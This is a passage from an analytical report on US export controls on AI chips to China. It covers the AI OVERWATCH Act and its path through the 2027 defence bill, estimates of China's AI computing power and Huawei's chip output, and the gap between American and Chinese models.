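The last row shows a gap in the tests for restricted chips, which ignore memory bandwidth. Nvidia could therefore repeat its H20 design with faster memory, although Khawam writes that chipmakers could not design future products around the rules. BIS could still refuse a licence for such a chip, but the statute would not require it to.

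The committee's text also cancels existing licences for covered chips and freezes new ones until 14 days after the administration gives Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. That would have cancelled any unused approvals among those covering 879,000 chips. BIS could not change the thresholds until 24 months after Congress received the strategy, and would then need other departments' approval and have to consult Congress first.

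The bill would loosen controls elsewhere. A "trusted" American company could install AI chips in most countries without the usual licences if it kept ownership and control of the chips. To qualify, it would have to meet security standards, keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and cap ownership from countries of concern at 10%. The Senate version adds checks on customers. A large cloud provider could expand in Poland or India without waiting for BIS to approve a licence. The exemption favours American cloud companies over local ones, although BIS would have to consider extending it to allies.

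### What the arms-sales model can do

Mast took the notice period from the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Under that law, the executive must tell Congress about major arms sales, usually 30 days in advance, and Congress can pass a joint resolution to stop them. Khawam reports that members have introduced about 300 such resolutions and that none has blocked a sale.

The closest attempt shows why the number understates their influence. In 1986 both houses voted to stop a missile sale to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him only after he had removed Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the package.

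Most of the bargaining happens before formal notice. The State Department gives the committees confidential details of a planned sale, typically 20 to 40 days before that notice, and staff ask for briefings and examine the buyer. If the chair or senior opposition member of a responsible committee objects, the department generally holds the sale back until they reach an agreement. These holds have no legal force, but administrations respect them because doing so avoids a public quarrel over a friendly government, and because ignoring them could lead Congress to pass stricter laws.

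An administration willing to accept a conflict with Congress can ignore a hold, as Trump's did in February 2025 when it formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. The AI OVERWATCH Act would face a similar situation, since its supporters want to constrain an administration that favours chip sales. Khawam therefore doubts that informal holds would develop for chips. The bill couldn't simply make holds binding. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down arrangements that let part of Congress overturn an executive decision without passing a law, and a binding hold by one committee chair would raise the same problem.

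Even so, the notice would give Congress information while it was still useful. Mast published the records months after BIS had approved the 879,000 chips. With 30 days' notice, the committees would have seen each buyer and quantity before BIS granted the licence. The workload looks manageable, since BIS expected the January rule to add about 100 applications a year.

The Senate's April bill relies only on this effect. It has the 30-day wait, extended to 60 days for notices sent between 10 July and 7 September, but no clause on joint resolutions. Congress could still pass a law blocking a sale, but the Senate would usually need 60 votes to bring it to a final vote. Mast's bill includes a special procedure that lets the Senate reach that vote by simple majority.

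The mandatory refusal limits an unwilling administration more firmly than the notice requirement does. Khawam would prefer that Congress review sales of the strongest chips too, rather than ban them, because a ban can outlast the reasons for it. The satellite controls of 1999 support this concern, since Congress did not let the president relax them until 2013. But review can stop a sale only if Congress acts in time and overcomes a veto, whereas a ban requires no further action from Congress.

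A ban would also give courts the clear prohibition that Changji Esquel's case lacked. But if BIS licensed a restricted chip anyway, neither the exporter nor the buyer would challenge the license, and members of Congress generally cannot sue to enforce a statute. Congress would have to rely on hearings and its control of BIS's budget.

### The objection about presidential authority

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, objected to the bill before the committee vote. He shared a social-media post that described it as an attack on the president's authority, adding the comment "Correct." Other critics argued that the bill intrudes on the president's constitutional power over foreign affairs.

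The constitutional argument is weak, because the president's control over dual-use exports comes mainly from statutes such as ECRA, through which Congress delegated its own power over foreign commerce. Congress has also banned some exports directly, such as weapons exports to countries that sponsor terrorism, subject to a presidential waiver. Courts have never struck down the joint-resolution procedure for arms sales. A president would have a better case against a law that interfered with a power the Constitution gives the office itself, such as recognising foreign governments.

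The practical objection is stronger. A president who can offer or withhold chips can use them to bargain with China, and a statutory ban removes the most powerful chips from those negotiations. Supporters of the ban intend this, and want to exclude the B200 because Trump was willing to negotiate over the H20 and then the H200.

The bill's Senate sponsor, Jim Banks, avoids the conflict by presenting the bill as support for the president. His office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) says the bill "codifies President Trump's restrictions" on the most advanced chips. This is a fair description for Blackwell chips, since BIS already presumes denial. But the administration can currently drop that presumption quickly, as it did for the H200.

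### The 2027 defence bill

The president could easily have vetoed the AI OVERWATCH Act as a separate bill, so its sponsors attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. When Trump vetoed the 2021 defence bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him nine days later.

The disadvantage is that the chip measures depend on votes about other subjects. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026) reports that by mid-July 2026 the Senate's planned amendment to its defence bill contained the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Democrats then blocked debate on the whole bill because of the war in Iran and its cost. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its own version on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats voted against it over the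 war, though the committee vote on the chip measure had been nearly unanimous.

The autumn scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed gave the three measures new momentum. US officials have accused a former Megaspeed executive, with whom Jensen Huang had a relationship, of links to Chinese intelligence, an accusation China denies. Huang told Congress in early December that he had not shared sensitive information, and was due to testify again behind closed doors on 10 December, Shepardson and Freifeld report. The measures were already in the Senate's text in July, before the hearings, but the hearings may explain why they were not dropped at the end, as the GAIN AI Act had been. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measures needed on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

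The main restrictions changed over the year:

| | Strongest chips, such as the B200 | Congress's role |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | Same treatment as the H200 | 30 days' notice and a joint resolution |
| House committee text, January 2026 | Mandatory refusal, with thresholds fixed for at least 24 months after the strategy | 30 days' notice and a joint resolution |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | Mandatory refusal, with thresholds fixed for at least 24 months after the strategy | 30 days' notice |
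| Defence bill, December 2026 | Ban on Blackwell exports to China for 18 months | Power over advanced chip exports |

Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) described the January text as a ban of at least two years. The cut to 18 months matters because it could give the current president time to decide on sales after the ban ends. If he signed the bill in December 2026 and the ban began then, it would end in June 2028, about seven months before his term does. A two-year ban would have left that decision almost entirely to his successor. A shorter ban is also less likely to outlive its purpose, as the satellite controls did, but Congress would have to renew it to keep Blackwell chips out of a president's negotiations.

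House leaders released the bill's text on 8 December 2026 and planned a vote as early as that week. As of that date, the bill still needed to pass the House and Senate and go to the president.

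## The effect of export controls on China's AI computing power

The chip measures in the 2027 defence bill assume that export controls hold China back in AI. To different supporters, that may mean leaving Chinese developers with less computing power, slowing the Chinese military's adoption of AI, or keeping American AI models further ahead. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about advanced AI, not semiconductors, which would make the American lead in models the main test of whether they work.

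Controls can achieve one of these aims and miss another. A trained model with 70 billion parameters fits in the memory of a single H200, so an army can run one on a few servers even if the country is short of chips. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but a developer can partly offset a shortage with better methods or by learning from a rival's model.

Military use is the hardest of the three to measure. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites research on companies and institutes that won several AI contracts from China's armed forces. Nearly three-quarters of them, according to that research, were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. Controls on military buyers alone would therefore miss most of these suppliers. The contracts don't show how many chips the armed forces use, or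 whether a chip shortage has delayed the armed forces.

Nobody can observe how much computing power China would have had without the controls. Chinese companies would have bought more from Nvidia and probably less from Huawei. But the Chinese government had made domestic chips a goal by 2015, so some of Huawei's growth would have happened anyway. Comparing China with the United States doesn't isolate the effect of the controls either, because American companies have also had far more money to spend on data centres.

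### China's share of the world's computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. It starts from chip sales and uses company accounts and analysts' estimates to work out who owns the chips, leaving out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records instead. By that estimate, about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in China, including chips made there, and 72% is in the United States.

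Smuggling explains much of the difference. The ownership figures imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, and China's 5% is a little over 1 million. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is 660,000, which would raise China's share to about 8%. Its range of 290,000 to 1.6 million would put the share between about 6.5% and 12%.

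An older Epoch AI dataset of large computing clusters, which CNAS uses, puts China's share at about 14% in early 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because outsiders can see so little of the country's infrastructure. The newer percentages come from different methods, so the drop from 14% does not reliably measure any decline in China's share, although American companies have added capacity very quickly since then.

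Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, more than all Chinese companies together had bought legally. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

### Counting Chinese chips in H200s

In January 2026 CNAS estimated that China would make AI chips equal to 390,000 H200s that year. It averaged two forecasts, one from the research firm SemiAnalysis and one from Bloomberg, after converting them by total processing performance (TPP):

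H200-equivalents = number of chips × TPP of each chip ÷ 15,824

Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 752 × 16, or about 12,030, which is 0.76 times the H200's. CNAS assumed that the planned 910D would match the H100, which has the same TPP as the H200.

| Forecast for 2026 | Chips | H200s per chip | H200-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
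| SemiAnalysis | 300,000 910Cs | 0.76 | 228,000 |
| Bloomberg | 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 910Ds | 0.76 and 1.00 | 556,000 |
| Average | | | 392,000 |

CNAS estimated that the January 2026 rule could let almost 900,000 H200-equivalents into China, over twice the expected Chinese production. The rule caps sales to China at 50% of sales to American customers. CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, 85% of them to American customers, so the cap would allow 850,000 for China, and AMD's MI325X would make up the rest. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* cites a wider range for Chinese output from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, of 227,400 to 606,400 Hopper-equivalents a year (Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H100 and H200). On that range, the imports allowed under the cap would equal between one and a half and four years of Chinese production.

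IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that exports at the full cap would raise China's processing power by over 250% from its projected 2026 baseline. That figure can be right only if the baseline is roughly one year's new chips, because the increase would be under 90% of the million or more H100-equivalents that Chinese companies already owned.

The comparison with Chinese production is also outdated. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei alone would make 1.5 million AI chips that year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is more than double CNAS's figure for all of China and about equal to the cap. Huawei achieved this largely by finding memory that earlier forecasts had not included.

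| Chip | Estimated output, 2026 | Likely memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory of a kind China can make in volume |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The exact mix is uncertain, but the total matches what Huawei reportedly expected to ship. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures speculative. The 880,000 figure also overstates what Huawei's chips can do. Half of them are 950PRs, which read memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, less than half the H100's speed. This makes them better suited to processing a prompt than to writing the answer.

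Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 on the same measure. Huawei's output is under 4% of that, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. The H200s that Nvidia sold to China under licence in 2026 made little difference to this gap, since they equal about a tenth of Huawei's estimated output for the year.

### Memory supply and manufacturing yields

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., September 2025) identified HBM as the bottleneck in Huawei's production. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026.

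Estimates of China's own HBM output differ widely. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* forecasts about 7 million units in 2026, enough for about 600,000 AI chips if each chip needs eight stacks and 70% of the packaged chips work. (The source calls the units dies, but the arithmetic works only if they are finished stacks.) Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips, at four stacks each, implies about a million working stacks. Packaging losses and other Chinese buyers explain only a small part of the gap. On quality, Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China one generation behind in HBM, while Epoch AI puts it two behind.

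The logic dies have a separate problem, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. A simple model of yield, the share of dies that work, is:

yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

Epoch AI uses a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres to illustrate how yield falls as dies get larger. If 70% of those dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. The 910C uses two dies of about 665 square millimetres, for which the same calculation gives a yield of 18%. Huawei cut the dies in the 950 to about 400 square millimetres, which raises the yield to 35%. The 70% is an assumption, since SMIC does not publish its yields, but the calculation shows why Huawei accepted a smaller and weaker chip.

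Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if smuggling added ten times as much memory as the domestic supply, Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

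### The gap between American and Chinese models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the gap in computing power would imply. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, they have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the British government found recent Chinese models to be four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

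Percentage gaps are less informative. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. At the end of October, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis changed its tests, adding real software engineering, research tasks and more questions that developers cannot see in advance. Qi Ruifeng's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026) reports that the top American model now scores 65 and the top Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth in the world on the old tests to twelfth on the new ones.

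A chip shortage can't make a model fall eight places overnight, so the older tests probably understated the gap. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. A lag of six months to a year fits most of this evidence, and it was more likely growing than shrinking at the end of 2026.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that all the differences between China and the US in talent, models and applications came down to computing power, according to meeting minutes in Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. He said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind and had computing power equal to about 20,000 Nvidia chips from the H100 family. DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes, but Fortune (2026) reports that it paused a funding round partly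 because Liang was frustrated by reports of his remarks, which suggests that the leak was broadly genuine.

Liang named a lack of capital alongside the export controls, but he was raising money and so had a reason to describe the problem as one that money could solve. Khawam reports that at a January 2026 conference, Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20% chance that the leading AI company would be Chinese within five years and cited the same shortage.

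The minutes also indicate how much factors other than computing power have helped DeepSeek. The company reportedly achieved comparable results with about one-twentieth of its American rivals' computing power. According to CNAS, American computing power has roughly tripled each year, so a company with a twentieth as much would be about 2.7 years behind if only computing power mattered. Liang estimates the lag at around half that.

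Better methods account for part of the difference. Bloomberg Intelligence describes Chinese companies as taking a leaner approach while American ones rely on plentiful chips. Most Chinese developers also publish their models, and Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. Outside developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. Smuggled chips also helped. CSIS lists them among the hardware behind DeepSeek's models, and Liang reportedly told investors that the company could "acquire some noncompliant chips", according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

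Another cause is distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. Nobody has published a good measure of how much it contributed. American companies have been trying to stop it, and Qi, an AI entrepreneur, thinks their efforts will make Chinese developers rely more on their own chips and data. If the gap grew in late 2026 because those efforts worked, the chip controls contributed less to it. Qi also suspects that American models now help to build their successors. In that case, a lead in computing power could compound, and the controls would matter more than they did in 2024.

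### What the controls have cost

Nvidia has lost the most sales. Its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion in the quarter to July 2025, after the April ban, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. But its total revenue from data-centre computing was $33.8 billion, only 1% less than in the previous quarter and 50% more than a year earlier, because other customers wanted its chips.

Many smaller suppliers had no such boom to offset their losses. In a 2024 staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani and three other economists examined US companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers' shares underperformed, wiping out about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, bank borrowing and employment also fell. The study mostly covers the years before the AI boom, so its total is a poor guide to what chip companies lose today.

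Lost sales could also leave less money for research. Nvidia shows no sign of this, as its research and development spending rose from $7.3 billion in fiscal 2023 to $12.9 billion in fiscal 2025. Spending might have risen faster with more Chinese revenue, but a lack of money was hardly what limited it. Equipment makers have more to lose, since China often provides a fifth or more of their sales.

Some of the spending goes to foreign companies whose products the controls don't cover. Epoch AI reports that Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that bond dies together, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. Huawei plans to use this kind of bonding to stack its logic dies because it can't buy the machines needed to print finer circuits.

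Lifting the controls would have a drawback too while memory is scarce, because chips made for China would use memory needed for other customers' chips. The Institute for Progress calculates that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. Since a B200 has more than twice the computing power of an H200, each exported H200 would deprive other customers of 1.7 times its own computing power. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that memory makers cannot expand supply at all.

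Chinese chip companies have grown quickly under the export controls. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new AI computing power in China. Revenue at Cambricon, another AI chip designer, was more than forty times higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. CSIS says Beijing has used the controls to justify large investments in two more designers, Biren and Moore Threads. Chinese toolmakers are also entering new fields. Naura, for example, unveiled a die-bonding machine in March 2026. Subsidies and worldwide demand for AI chips would have helped all of these companies even without the controls.

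### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

David Sacks and Nvidia see this growth as evidence that the controls are counterproductive. As Khawam summarises their case, strict limits give Huawei and Cambricon the market, revenue and leverage that American companies would otherwise have. Jensen Huang adds that most AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips, which makes it hard to switch to another make. Huang said in an April 2026 interview that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first, according to a transcript (2026). Models tuned to Huawei's designs would then draw other users to its hardware.

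There is some evidence of this. The leaked minutes describe DeepSeek working closely with Huawei and using its own programming language to depend less on Nvidia's software. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If the claim is true, it strongly supports Huang. But DeepSeek had earlier failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia's.

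Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, argues that the incentive to build chips matters little if a country can't make enough of them. He calls China's lack of advanced chips, and its inability to produce them at scale, the "central bottleneck" that keeps it from overtaking the United States in AI. Chris McGuire makes the same case in CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), estimating that Huawei would produce only about 5% of Nvidia's total even under assumptions he considered very aggressive, including output of 800,000 chips in 2025.

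Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei did make 800,000 chips in 2025. McGuire therefore underestimated its volume, though not by enough to change his conclusion, and Huawei depended on foreign dies and memory to make them. The administration's estimate was further off. According to Tom's Hardware, officials who favoured H200 sales believed that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate is 430,000.

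The two arguments concern different controls. A ban on selling H200s gives Huawei more customers, as Sacks argues, but restrictions on HBM and chipmaking equipment limit how many chips it can make for them. If Huawei already sells everything it produces, extra demand can't raise its output much in the next few years. The minutes suggest that it does, since Liang named production capacity as Huawei's main constraint, and Huawei allotted DeepSeek only 16,000 of its new chips. On present evidence, Pottinger is right about the rest of this decade.

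The long-term effect is less certain. Guaranteed customers make it safer for Chinese companies to invest in memory plants and equipment that will take years to pay off. American sales would remove that guarantee only if Beijing let the chips in, and in 2026 it mostly kept them out. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he is leading more than 2,000 Chinese companies towards over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. The companies would probably continue with a plan on that scale even if American licensing policy changed.

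Huawei's output in 2027 will be a good test, because the stockpile of foreign memory should be gone by then. A fall in output would support Pottinger's view. If output kept rising without more smuggling, Chinese memory makers would have advanced faster than most analysts expect, although that alone wouldn't prove that the controls caused this.

Huawei's order books would test Sacks's argument more directly. If Tencent and ByteDance cut their orders from Huawei after receiving H200s in August 2026, and Huawei then invested less, American sales do slow its progress, but not if Huawei sold the same chips to other waiting customers. Yields at SMIC and the memory maker CXMT would show how soon supply could catch up with demand, and a record of which chips trained each leading Chinese model would test Huang's claim about software. The companies hold nearly all of this data, and Chinese ones have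 little reason to publish it while the US government is deciding what to restrict next.
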